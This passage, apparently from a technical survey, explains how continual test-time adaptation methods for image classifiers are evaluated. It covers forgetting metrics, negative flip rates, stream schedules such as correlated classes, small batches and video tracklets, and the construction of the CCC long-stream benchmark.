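The models kept adapting while they classified the clean images, which makes the test more lenient because a damaged model has time to recover. At a batch size of 64, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images give 782 updates. A model that started 26 points below its original accuracy and recovered steadily over the first 100 batches would show an average loss of only 1.7 points. Tent's fall to 0 per cent is more serious because even a long run of clean images did not restore its accuracy.

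EATA's accuracy on the clean test may also be inflated. Press and colleagues found that its official code computes each weight's importance from clean ImageNet validation images. The clean test uses the same validation set, so the penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on images that may later appear in the test. In their own version, they computed the importance from the first 2,000 images of the stream instead.

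Clean accuracy does not measure what a model has retained from earlier corruptions. A full reset, for example, brings F to zero even though it erases everything the model learned about noise, fog and the other corruptions.

### Earlier conditions

To measure how much accuracy a model has lost on earlier corruptions, researchers have to test it on them again. The standard tool, taken from continual learning, is a matrix of accuracies. After each condition, the researcher saves a copy of the model and tests it on separate images from every condition. Entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on condition j after the model has adapted to conditions 1 to i. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) uses this matrix for supervised learning, and Nguyen and colleagues brought similar notation to CTTA.

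Suppose adapter X from the earlier example produces the following matrix, again in per cent.

| | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After A | 48 | 42 | 55 |
| After A and B | 50 | 53 | 48 |
| After A, B and C | 30 | 46 | 52 |

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier condition with the accuracy just after the model had adapted to it:

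BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σⱼ [R(K, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to K − 1

For X this gives [(30 − 48) + (46 − 53)]/2 = −12.5 points. A negative value means forgetting.

Other papers summarise the matrix differently. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) compares the final accuracy with the best accuracy since the model first learned the task. X reached 50 per cent on A after adapting to B, so its loss on A becomes 20 points instead of 18, and its mean forgetting is 13.5. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses "backward transfer" for the average of the entries below the diagonal, with no subtraction. By that definition, X's backward transfer is (50 + 30 + 46)/3 = 42 instead of −12.5.

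Adaptation can still be worthwhile when a method forgets in this sense. X lost 18 points on A but is still 10 points better there than the source model, and its final average over the three conditions is 42.7 per cent, against the source model's 40. X's main weakness is on C, where it is 8 points worse than the source model. Backward transfer leaves out C because no later condition follows it.

Nguyen and colleagues' forward transfer can detect this kind of problem. It is R(t, t) minus the accuracy of a fresh model adapted to condition t alone, averaged over all conditions after the first. If fresh models reached 54 per cent on B and 61 on C, the forward transfer of X would be [(53 − 54) + (52 − 61)]/2 = −5 points. Tent's high error on brightness in the continual CIFAR-10-C stream suggests the same kind of damage.

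The supervised literature is a convenient source of published values for backward transfer. *Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports −3.33 points on CIFAR-100 for its own method and −7.14 for an earlier method, EASE. Both methods learn new classes from labelled images, so their scores are not a target for CTTA.

CTTA studies often repeat the conditions and compare rounds instead, as in the driving stream. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* reports that Tent's average score over the four conditions fell by 8.1 points between the first and tenth rounds. Here too, the models adapt during each visit, so the scores combine what a model has kept with how quickly it relearns.

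Guha Majumdar and Saha made a similar comparison on a separate stream of 256 batches without resets. Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, and Tent's accuracy on it rose from 74.4 to 76.4 per cent. BN adaptation carries nothing from one batch to the next, so its score of 72.46 per cent both times suggests that the same images came back. Some of Tent's improvement may therefore come from having already trained on them.

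Backward transfer can indicate no forgetting even when a method has retained nothing useful from earlier conditions. It is zero for the source model, which never changes, and for BN adaptation, which has nothing to forget. It is also close to zero for a model that collapses during the first condition and never recovers, because its accuracy is equally low at the start and end of the comparison.

The full matrix also takes a lot of work, because 15 corruptions give 105 entries below the diagonal and each requires a separate test on labelled images. In CIFAR-10-C, the researcher would have to set some photographs aside, since every corruption uses the same 10,000. If one condition fades gradually into the next, there is no obvious point at which to save the model. *Online Distillation with Continual Learning for Cyclic Domain Shifts* (2023) avoids the need for boundaries by testing the current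 model on data from a fixed interval earlier in the stream. It also tests the final model on the whole stream.

### Negative flips

Average accuracy can rise even as the model starts to get some familiar images wrong. A negative flip is an image that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model does not. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* uses the rate of such flips, following a 2021 definition by Yan and colleagues, as a measure of accumulated error. With f₀ for the source model, fₜ for the adapted one and n images,

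NFR = (1/n) · number of images with f₀(xᵢ) = yᵢ and fₜ(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

A positive flip, conversely, is an error that adaptation corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. For example, adapter Y raised accuracy on condition C from 60 to 61 per cent. Out of 100 images, it might have kept 52 of the source model's 60 correct answers and corrected nine of its errors. The negative flip rate would then be 8 per cent, although Y's harm rate is zero. Negative flips matter if people have come to rely on the model for particular kinds of image, because new errors on those images are harder to anticipate than old ones.

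Calculating the exact negative flip rate requires both models' predictions on every image, but published accuracies set limits on it. The rate cannot exceed the source model's accuracy or the adapted model's error, and it must be at least as large as any overall loss of accuracy. For CoTTA's fall from 73.3 to 57.7 per cent on brightness, the rate must lie between 15.6 and 42.3 per cent. Over the whole CIFAR-10-C stream, CoTTA's error is 16.2 per cent, so average accuracy only limits the rate to between 0 and 16.2 per cent.

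*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports the rates as curves over repeated streams. CoTTA's kept rising even in a case where it was more accurate than a version with a fixed teacher.

The negative flip rate is not very informative for conditions that the source model handles badly. An unadapted ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 1.8 per cent of ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, according to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. If an adapted model's accuracy on those images fell to 0 per cent, its negative flip rate would be 1.8 per cent. The rate also does not count the loss of anything learned during adaptation. When adapter X's accuracy on condition A falls from 48 to 30 per cent, it has no negative flips if it still correctly classifies the 20 per cent of images that the source model got right. Like the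 other measures here, the rate does not reflect the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

### When forgetting matters

Online accuracy cannot reveal forgetting on its own, because it counts each image once, using the model as it stood when the image arrived. In the matrix for X, the final accuracy on A could be 10 or 50 per cent instead of 30, and the online scores of 45, 50 and 50 would not change. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, ETA and EATA had almost identical errors on severe Gaussian noise, 64.9 and 65.0 per cent. But EATA, which differs from ETA only in penalizing changes to important weights, had much higher clean accuracy afterwards.

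Whether such a loss matters depends on which images the model will see next. If a camera lens is permanently scratched, every later image will show the scratch, so accuracy on unscratched images no longer has practical value. A method that preserves that accuracy may even do worse on the later images, because it adapts less to the scratch.

If an old condition returns, the accuracy lost to forgetting depends on how quickly the model recovers. Suppose condition A comes back for 500 batches, and X starts at 30 per cent and climbs steadily to 48 over the first 50. Forgetting then lowers average accuracy over the visit by 0.9 points. Online accuracy on a stream in which A returns would already include this loss. This is a good argument for testing on streams with realistic repetition instead of treating every drop in the matrix as a failure.

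Developers seldom know in advance which conditions will return or for how long. If A came back for only 50 batches, the same recovery would lower average accuracy by 9 points. Averaging over a long period also hides the fact that the extra errors all come at the beginning, when the conditions have just changed.

Clean images are the most likely to return, since fog lifts and night ends. The source model was also most accurate on clean images, so its accuracy can fall furthest on them. Niu and colleagues gave a similar reason for measuring clean accuracy, because deployed models often receive both clean and shifted images.

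## The order in which conditions and classes arrive

The stream's shift schedule determines whether an old condition returns and how soon. In the standard stream, every corruption lasts equally long, the switch from one to the next is abrupt, each batch contains a single corruption, and the classes are thoroughly mixed. Researchers have varied each of these features. Some variations barely affect the scores, but others make the best method in a comparison one of the worst.

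| Feature of the schedule | Standard stream | Alternative | Where the alternative appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity over time | Always 5 | Rises from 1 to 5 and falls again | CoTTA's gradual test |
| Boundaries between conditions | Abrupt | Blurred | BECoTTA, CCC |
| Durations | Equal, each condition once | Irregular, with returns | DPCore's Continual Dynamic Change |
| Conditions in a batch | One | Several | SAR's mixed test |
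| Order of classes | Shuffled | Runs of the same class | NOTE, LAME, RoTTA's Practical TTA |
| Images per batch | Usually 64 or 200 | As few as one | SAR, SEGA |
| Neighbouring images | Unrelated photographs | Frames of the same object | Tracklets from video |

### Abrupt, gradual and blurred changes

Joining the corruptions into one stream helps some methods and hurts others. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) compares the continuous stream with separate runs on each corruption. Most methods did no better on the continuous stream, and many did worse. CoTTA did better on the stream for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so adapting to earlier corruptions evidently helped it with later ones.

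In CoTTA's gradual test, severity rises from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the type of corruption changes. If each step lasts equally long, each corruption has nine stretches with a mean severity of 2.8, and only one is at severity 5. The gradual stream therefore has milder images as well as gentler transitions, and BN adaptation's lower error on it comes entirely from the milder images. A researcher could isolate the effect of the pace by presenting the same stretches in random order, since any change in a method's error would then come from the order.

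Blurred boundaries make a change gradual by mixing images from the old and new conditions, whereas CCC fades one corruption into the next within the images themselves. Maharana and colleagues describe the version that came with BECoTTA, a 2024 method. Near a transition, the probability of drawing an image from the old condition falls while the probability for the new one rises, so some batches contain both. Each condition still lasts a long time, however, and mixed batches make up only a small part of the stream.

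*DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence that a few batches containing two corruptions do little harm. The method keeps the weights of a vision transformer fixed and learns prompts, which are extra tokens that enter the network with the image. It stores each prompt with the feature statistics of the batches that produced it and reuses the prompt when similar batches arrive. In one test on ImageNet-C, images arrived singly and the method collected 64 before each update, so a batch could contain images from before and after a change of corruption. A stream of 11,730 batches with 14 changes has at most 14 such mixed batches. The error was 41.2 per cent, against 39.9 per cent with ordinary batches of 64.

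### The Dirichlet parameter

Two of the irregular schedules use the same random recipe, the Dirichlet distribution. One draw from it gives a list of shares that add up to 1, such as the proportions of ten classes in a batch. When all K categories have the same parameter δ, the average share is always 1/K, and δ controls how unequal the shares are. The chance that two images drawn with the same shares belong to the same category is

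(δ + 1) / (Kδ + 1)

For ten categories, this is 92 per cent at δ = 0.01, 55 per cent at 0.1, 18 per cent at 1 and 11 per cent at 10. Even shares would give 10 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues apply the distribution to conditions, with δ = 1 as their default. Yuan, Xie and Li, in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, apply it to classes, with δ = 0.1. In both cases a small value lets one category dominate for a while. For conditions, this produces long, stable stretches much like those of the standard stream. For classes, it produces runs of the same kind of object, which the standard stream never has. A small δ therefore makes DPCore's schedule more like the standard stream and the schedule of Yuan and colleagues less like it. (At one point they write as though correlation grew with δ, which contradicts their own definition.)

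The effect of δ also depends on the number of classes. At δ = 0.1, two images from the same draw share a class 10 per cent of the time with 100 classes, compared with 55 per cent with ten. A test at δ = 0.1 is therefore much milder on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C, at least in the mix of classes within a batch.

### Irregular durations

In the schedule that Zhang and colleagues call Continual Dynamic Change, conditions return several times, for short or long stretches. They also built a version without the Dirichlet distribution. This version picks a condition at random, then a random number of batches, and repeats until no batches remain. The table gives their error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ViT-Base network.

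| Method | Equal blocks | Dirichlet, δ = 1 | Random condition and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| CoTTA | 54.8 | – | 55.0 |
| RoTTA | 48.2 | 53.1 | – |
| EcoTTA | 48.0 | – | 51.6 |
| SAR | 45.6 | – | 47.4 |
| ViDA | 43.4 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| DPCore | 39.9 | 42.1 | 43.2 |

ViDA, which adds small trainable modules to the network, ranks second when the blocks are equally long. With random durations, its error rises by 8.4 points, and it falls behind SAR and EcoTTA. Tent clearly improves on the source model with equal blocks, but that gain almost disappears with random durations, and under the Dirichlet schedule Tent does worse than the source model. CoTTA's error hardly changes, but it was only one point lower than the source model's with equal blocks.

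Larger values of δ make the conditions switch more often. At δ = 10, most of the earlier methods did about as well as the source model or worse. SAR still had an error of 50.2 per cent, and DPCore had an error of 43.1 per cent.

Results on driving scenes are similar. In the regular cycle of fog, night, rain and snow, CoTTA's score stayed at 58.6 per cent mIoU in each of three rounds. Under Continual Dynamic Change, where the cycle is less regular, its score fell from 58.0 to 57.3 and then to 56.5, slightly below the source model's 56.7.

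Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations. A short stretch of one condition gives a method too little data to adapt, later updates overwrite earlier ones, and what a method learns from one condition can hurt its performance in another. They have direct evidence for the last explanation. A prompt learned on Gaussian noise cut the error on shot noise from 51.8 to 40.4 per cent, nearly as low as the 39.9 per cent from a prompt learned on shot noise. On the contrast corruption, the same prompt raised the error from 91.4 to 95.7 per cent. For a method with a single set of weights, such mismatches will occur more often when the schedule switches conditions often.

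The comparison favours DPCore in one respect, because its designers also devised the schedule, and a store of reusable prompts suits conditions that keep coming back. They used the same settings for every method on both kinds of stream. That is realistic, since a deployed system does not know its schedule in advance, but some of the older methods might have done better with settings chosen for conditions that last only briefly.

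### Several conditions in one batch

Rapid switching can also put several conditions into the same batch, which batch normalisation handles poorly. In the earlier fog example, the channel had mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2 on clear images, and 0.7 and 0.1 on foggy ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.22. After normalisation, the clear images average −0.69 and the foggy ones +0.69, whereas both would average zero if they were normalised in separate batches. Later layers then receive a weather-related difference that normalisation should have removed.

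Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested this case as well as streams sorted by class and batches of one image. They used networks with batch, group and layer normalisation. Only batch normalisation depends on the other images in the batch. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Network and method | Mixed corruptions | Classes in order | Batch size 1 |
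|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation: source | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| EATA | 26.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation: source | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 13.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| EATA | 38.1 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| SAR | 38.3 | 37.2 | 34.5 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation: source | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 16.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| EATA | 55.7 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
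| SAR | 57.1 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

SAR is their own method. Like EATA, it skips images with uncertain predictions. It also looks for weights at which a small disturbance would not raise the entropy much, by minimising the worst entropy within a small radius ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(x; θ + ε) ]

SAR is designed to limit the damage from the occasional image that produces a very large gradient. It also resets the adjustable weights if the running average of the entropy falls too low, because a model that assigns every image to one class is usually very confident and so has low entropy.

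A method can tolerate one departure from the standard stream and fail under another. With batch normalisation, EATA improved on the source model when the corruptions were mixed, but its accuracy fell below 1 per cent when the classes came in order. Tent on the vision transformer gained more than 17 points with ordered classes but lost 13 with mixed corruptions. The mixed stream has 750,000 images, so its length may have contributed to that loss. But at severity 3, a mixed stream of the same length raised Tent's accuracy on the transformer from 53.8 to 70.2 per cent. Mixing and length were therefore not enough to cause the failure without severe corruption.

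Averages over the 15 corruptions also hide how much accuracy on some corruptions varies between runs. With ordered classes, the standard deviation of SAR's accuracy on the transformer over three runs was 7.4 points for shot noise but 0.1 for defocus blur. In a single run, a difference of several points on one corruption may be due to chance.

### Neighbouring images of the same class

Temporal correlation is common outside benchmarks. A car on a motorway passes one vehicle after another, and a camera near an office records many people at the end of the working day. Shuffling the data removes this correlation, and batch normalisation relies on samples being uncorrelated.

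Suppose a network separates two classes by one feature, which has a mean of +1 in the first class, a mean of −1 in the second, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The network chooses the first class when the feature is above 0. It misclassifies an image only when the feature lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean towards the other class, so accuracy is 97.7 per cent. In a balanced batch the feature's mean is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing.

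Now suppose every image in the batch belongs to the first class. The batch mean is about +1, so subtracting it centres the images at 0. Half of them then fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent, though the corruption isn't the cause. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it doesn't change which side of 0 an image is on.

Accuracy also suffers when a batch contains an uneven mix of the two classes. If the first class supplies a share p of the images, the batch mean is 2p − 1. Accuracy on the batch is 88 per cent when p = 0.75 and 69 per cent when p = 0.9. The errors fall mainly on the more common class, because subtracting the batch mean moves its images towards the threshold.

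Yuan and colleagues combined correlated classes with changing corruptions in a setting they call Practical Test-Time Adaptation. The last two columns of the table show their error rates at severity 5 with batches of 64. The first column repeats the earlier results on the standard stream for comparison, but those runs used batches of 200 and a different order of corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled classes | CIFAR-10-C, correlated classes | CIFAR-100-C, correlated classes |
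|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| BN adaptation | 20.4 | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| LAME | – | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | – | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | – | 25.2 | 35.0 |

CoTTA goes from the lowest error among the first four methods to nearly the highest. Learning is not the only cause of the damage, because BN adaptation involves no learning and still does worse than the source model, by 31.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.5 points on CIFAR-100-C. The gap may be smaller on CIFAR-100-C partly because δ = 0.1 produces a weaker correlation with 100 classes.

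LAME leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions so that similar images in a batch tend to receive the same label. It benefits from the correlation because neighbouring images often share a label. However, the adjustment can only spread predictions that the source model already gets right. LAME cut the error on brightness from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, but on Gaussian noise it raised the error from 72.3 to 73.2.

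*NOTE* (2022) combines a form of normalisation that treats images individually with a small memory of past images, balanced by predicted class. The paper reports results on temporally correlated and uniformly distributed streams separately, so readers can tell whether a gain on one comes with a loss on the other. In Yuan and colleagues' test, which also changes the corruption, NOTE did well on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C its error rose from 45.7 per cent on the first corruption to 98.2 per cent on the last.

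RoTTA, the method of Yuan and colleagues, also keeps a memory, with room for 64 images shared equally among the predicted classes. When the memory has to give up an image, it drops the one with the highest score

1 / (1 + exp(−A/64)) + U / log C

where A is the image's age in the memory, U the entropy of its prediction and C the number of classes. Old and uncertain images leave first. RoTTA normalises with a slow running average of the memory's statistics, and a teacher and student learn from the stored images, with less weight on older ones.

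Replacing RoTTA's normalisation with ordinary batch statistics raised its error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.2 to 75.4 per cent, almost exactly the error of BN adaptation. Its balanced memory and careful training thus could not make up for bad statistics. Keeping the normalisation but replacing the teacher-student training with entropy minimisation raised the error to 78.2 per cent, so good statistics were not enough on their own.

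Correlated classes matter less to RoTTA on a vision transformer. Zhang and colleagues measured its error on ImageNet-C at 48.2 per cent on the standard stream, 49.5 with correlated classes and 53.1 under Continual Dynamic Change. The corresponding figures for DPCore were 39.9, 43.9 and 42.1. Irregular conditions therefore raised RoTTA's error more than correlated classes did, while the reverse was true for DPCore.

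### Small batches

A small batch can be unbalanced by chance, even when the stream is shuffled. In the two-class example, a random batch of four images has a one in eight chance of containing only one class. The feature has a standard deviation of 1.12 over both classes together, so the batch mean has a standard error of 0.56 with four images and 0.14 with 64. Shifting every feature by 0.56 would lower accuracy from 97.7 to about 90 per cent, while a shift of 0.14 would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

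When a batch contains only one image, a batch normalisation layer has to calculate its mean and variance from the positions within that image. This worked badly in the SAR paper, where Tent and EATA both fell to 0.1 per cent accuracy on the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. On the transformer, which does not use batch statistics, both methods gained at least 16 points over the source model.

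Published results conflict on whether other methods work at a batch size of one. Zhang and colleagues found that every method they tested did worse than the source model on ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a ViT-Base network with a source error of 55.8 per cent, but reports that all nine earlier methods tested improved on it. Tent, for instance, had an error of 43.8 per cent.

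Different learning rates are the most likely explanation. A learning rate that suits batches of 64 can easily be too large when the model takes 64 times as many steps, each based on one noisy prediction. Doloriel and colleagues tried two optimisers and three learning rates on ImageNet-C and reported the best combination, whereas Zhang and colleagues used published settings for their baselines. A poor score at batch size one may therefore reflect settings meant for larger batches as much as a weakness in the method.

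Doloriel and colleagues' own method, SEGA, hides 10 and then 20 per cent of the image and measures how much the entropy of the prediction changes at each step. SEGA resets the model if a running average of this sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It also skips updates on roughly the least sensitive fifth of the images. On the standard ImageNet-C stream, its error was 37.1 per cent, compared with 37.7 with only the reset rule, 49.0 with only the skipping rule, and 62.2 with neither. Most of the benefit on this stream comes from resetting at suitable moments.

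They also tested single images with the corruptions interleaved, in a setting called Continual Dynamic Change. M2A, a 2026 method that learns from partly masked images and has no reset or filter, had an error of 42.4 per cent in the standard order and 89.6 in the interleaved one. SEGA's error rose only from 37.1 to 39.7. The source model's error is 55.8 per cent in one test and 53.6 in the other, so the two do not use exactly the same images, but that difference is far too small to explain M2A's failure. On CIFAR-10-C, M2A's error rose only from 11.1 to 12.4 per cent, so testing on that dataset alone would not have revealed the problem.

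Tests on driving scenes usually use small batches because each image is large. *Beyond Entropy* (2023) reports a test on the Cityscapes-to-ACDC stream that used one image at a time. The source model scored 36.6 per cent mIoU, while Tent scored 34.6 in the first round and 11.6 in the tenth. In the SegFormer experiment by Wang and colleagues, which also used single images, Tent matched the source model in the first round. Batch size alone therefore does not determine how well a method performs.

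One remedy is to collect images in a buffer before each update. On the standard stream, DPCore had an error of 43.0 per cent with a buffer of eight single images and 41.2 per cent with a buffer of 64. The remedy fails under Continual Dynamic Change, because a buffer that fills slowly is likely to contain several conditions. Doloriel and colleagues found that buffers could hurt even on the standard stream. The buffered method they compared with SEGA had an error of 42.3 per cent with eight images and 50.1 per cent with 16, while SEGA had an error of 37.1 per cent without a buffer.

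A larger batch is not always better when classes are correlated. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tests batch sizes from 1 to 2,048 with a method called STAD, which adapts the classifier instead of relying on batch statistics. On two of the datasets with correlated labels, STAD did best with batches of about 16 images. When a batch contains only a few classes, there are fewer classes to confuse with one another, so STAD, like LAME, can benefit from correlation.

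### Recorded sequences of the same object

Drawing classes from a Dirichlet distribution produces runs of one class, such as dogs, but each image shows a different dog. A video shows the same dog many times from slightly different angles. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, first imitated this on CIFAR-10-C by filling batches with duplicated images. RoTTA's error rose from 27.6 to 66.8 per cent, far above the source model's 44.1 per cent. RoTTA's class-balanced memory evidently helps little when the images in it are copies of one another.

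They then built a benchmark called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD) from tracklets, short sequences that follow one object through a video. The videos come from TrackingNet, an object-tracking dataset. They took every fifth frame, cropped it around the object and resized the crop. The benchmark has more than 220,000 images of over 23,000 objects in 21 classes, or about ten images per object. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of the data and applied 14 of the usual corruptions to the test set at severity 5, one per run.

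The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The first uses a single frame of each object, in random order, as in a conventional test. The second uses whole tracklets in random order. The third also groups the tracklets into runs of the same class, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.0001. The entries are error rates in per cent.

| Method | Single frames, shuffled | Tracklets, shuffled | Tracklets, correlated classes |
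|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 62.4 | – | – |
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

SHOT-IM is the best of the eight methods on single frames but the worst of the three on tracklets. RoTTA, which is last of the eight on single frames, is first on tracklets. SHOT-IM trains the model to make confident predictions for each image and to spread its predictions evenly over the classes. With about ten frames per object, a batch of 64 contains only about seven objects, so spreading predictions evenly over 21 classes would require giving different labels to frames of the same object. The biased statistics of such batches also harm performance.

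Giving Tent and SHOT-IM the same kind of memory as RoTTA hardly helped, because the memory starts empty and fills with whatever comes first. Alhuwaider and colleagues filled it in advance with synthetic images, which they made by altering random noise until the network assigned it a chosen class. With this memory, SHOT-IM's error on shuffled tracklets fell from 93.4 to 48.9 per cent. On tracklets with correlated classes, it fell only to 91.7 per cent.

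The recorded sequences make only the relation between neighbouring images realistic. The corruptions are still artificial, each run has only one type, and the images are crops that always contain the object, which makes them easier than a camera's full view. The third level also uses an extreme Dirichlet parameter, so the second level is a cleaner test of what video adds. The second level alone brought Tent and SHOT-IM close to chance, which is about 95 per cent error for 21 equally common classes.

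### Does a fixed order help?

Maharana and colleagues describe the order of the standard stream as predictable, so methods might exploit it. A method could hardly learn in a single pass to prepare for shot noise when Gaussian noise appears, because each transition occurs only once. Methods more plausibly benefit from the similarity of neighbouring corruptions, since the stream begins with three kinds of noise followed by four kinds of blur. Researchers may also have chosen designs and settings that happen to suit this order.

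A direct test would run a method on the same batches in many orders, with the same settings. If the standard order gives the method an advantage, its error in that order should be clearly lower than its typical error in random orders. BN adaptation can again serve as a control because earlier batches do not affect its results, as *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) also points out. Testing whether a method learns the sequence itself would require two streams of repeated rounds, one with a fixed order and one reshuffled each round.

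DPCore's error on ImageNet-C was 39.9 per cent in the standard order and averaged 40.2 per cent over ten random orders, a difference of only 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the grouping of batches does not depend on their order if the groups are well separated. They extend this claim to the prompts, but that part is less certain, because the result of a series of gradient updates generally depends on their order.

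Yuan and colleagues compared one fixed, non-standard order of corruptions with ten others on streams with correlated classes. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error rose from 25.2 to 26.2 per cent, while Tent's fell from 86.0 to 82.3. On CIFAR-100-C, RoTTA's error rose from 35.0 to 35.9 per cent and Tent's from 92.8 to 93.2. BN adaptation's error stayed the same on both datasets. The ranking of the source model, BN adaptation, Tent, CoTTA, LAME, NOTE and RoTTA did not change on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the only change was that Tent moved just ahead of CoTTA at the bottom.

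The older ImageNet-C results also suggest that the standard order did not help CoTTA, though they come from different set-ups. Tent's error was 6.0 points below that of BN adaptation in the standard order and 5.6 points below it over ten orders. CoTTA's lead over BN adaptation was 5.9 points in the standard order and 9.1 over the ten. If the standard order had helped CoTTA, its lead should have been smaller in the others.

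There is better evidence that methods benefit from similar corruptions anywhere in the stream. When Zhang and colleagues told a method where each corruption began and had it learn a separate prompt for each, the mean error was 41.2 per cent. DPCore was not told the boundaries but could reuse prompts, and its mean error was 1.3 points lower. Its largest gain was on defocus blur, where the error fell from 58.8 to 47.2 per cent, but on zoom blur the error rose from 44.0 to 46.9 per cent. A method that stores what it has learned can benefit even when similar corruptions are far apart, while one that doesn't would presumably depend more on having them next to each other.

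Continual Dynamic Change makes the order of conditions irregular, but it also shortens the visits, adds many more transitions and brings conditions back. The much larger losses under this schedule are therefore not evidence that methods had exploited a predictable order. DPCore's error barely changed across ten random orders that kept the long, equal blocks. For DPCore, at least, the length of each visit seems to matter more than the predictability of the order.

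## Collapse on long streams and the CCC benchmark

Few of the streams described so far contain more than 750,000 images. A camera that takes one picture a second exceeds that number in under nine days. Press and colleagues built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test methods on longer streams. Its runs are ten times that length, and most of the methods they tested ended up less accurate than the source model.

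### Weaknesses of CIN-C

CIN-C, a stream of 750,000 images, was the usual long test at the time, but Press and colleagues thought it was too short. ETA's accuracy stays well above the source model's on CIN-C and shows no sign of collapse. CoTTA's accuracy declines but is still above the source model's at the end of the stream, so the stream is too short to show whether CoTTA would level off or keep falling.

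They also objected to its uneven difficulty. An unadapted ResNet-50 correctly classifies 1.8 per cent of images with impulse noise and 58.7 per cent of those with the brightness corruption, according to the error rates in *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy therefore jumps whenever the corruption changes, even for a fixed model, and a sudden drop may only mean that an easy corruption has ended. Scores also depend on the order of the corruptions. Over ten orders, Tent's average accuracy was 15.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and that of SLR, a method whose loss resembles entropy, was 12.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

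Their third complaint was that every change in CIN-C is abrupt. Dusk falls gradually, and so does dust on a lens.

### How CCC is built

CCC applies two corruptions to every image and slowly trades one for the other. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick two of the usual 15 corruptions, c₁ and c₂, and apply them in that order with severities s₁ and s₂. Severity runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which Press and colleagues obtained by interpolating between the original levels.
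2. Measure how hard each combination is. Two corruptions with 21 severities each give 441 combinations, and there are 210 ordered pairs, so the total is 92,610. For each one, an unadapted ResNet-50 classifies the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images. That comes to 463 million corrupted images.
3. Find a path from the first corruption to the second. It starts with s₂ at 0 and ends when s₁ reaches 0. Each move either lowers s₁ by 0.25 or raises s₂ by 0.25.
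4. At every point on the path, draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the validation set, crop and flip them at random, and corrupt them. This number sets the speed of change.
5. At the end of the path, let the second corruption take the place of the first, draw a new partner for it, and repeat until the run has 7.5 million images.

The path search in step 3 keeps the difficulty steady. If A(s₁, s₂) is the ResNet-50's accuracy from step 2, b is the target accuracy and L is the number of points on a path, the search picks the path with the smallest value of

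| (1/L) Σ A(s₁, s₂) − b |

where the sum runs over the points. For example, a path from Gaussian noise to fog might start with moderate noise and no fog, then alternate between slightly less noise and slightly more fog. Since only the average has to match the target, single points on the path can be easier or harder.

The targets are 34 per cent for CCC-Easy, 17 for CCC-Medium and 2 for CCC-Hard (the public code labels them 40, 20 and 0). Paths average 22.8 points on CCC-Easy and 33.9 on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard they always have 41, the number needed to lower one corruption from severity 5 to 0 and raise the other from 0 to 5. A typical transition on CCC-Medium thus lasts about 34,000 images at the fastest speed, with roughly 220 transitions per run, and about 170,000 images at the slowest, with roughly 44. With three speeds and three corruption orderings at each of the three difficulties,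 CCC has 27 runs, each with about 117,000 updates at a batch size of 64.

This process draws all its photographs from the same 50,000, so each one appears about 150 times per run, ten times as often as in CIN-C. Press and colleagues write that the process can go on without reusing images, but that is true only of the corrupted versions, because random crops and changing corruptions make exact repeats unlikely.

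### Results with a ResNet-50

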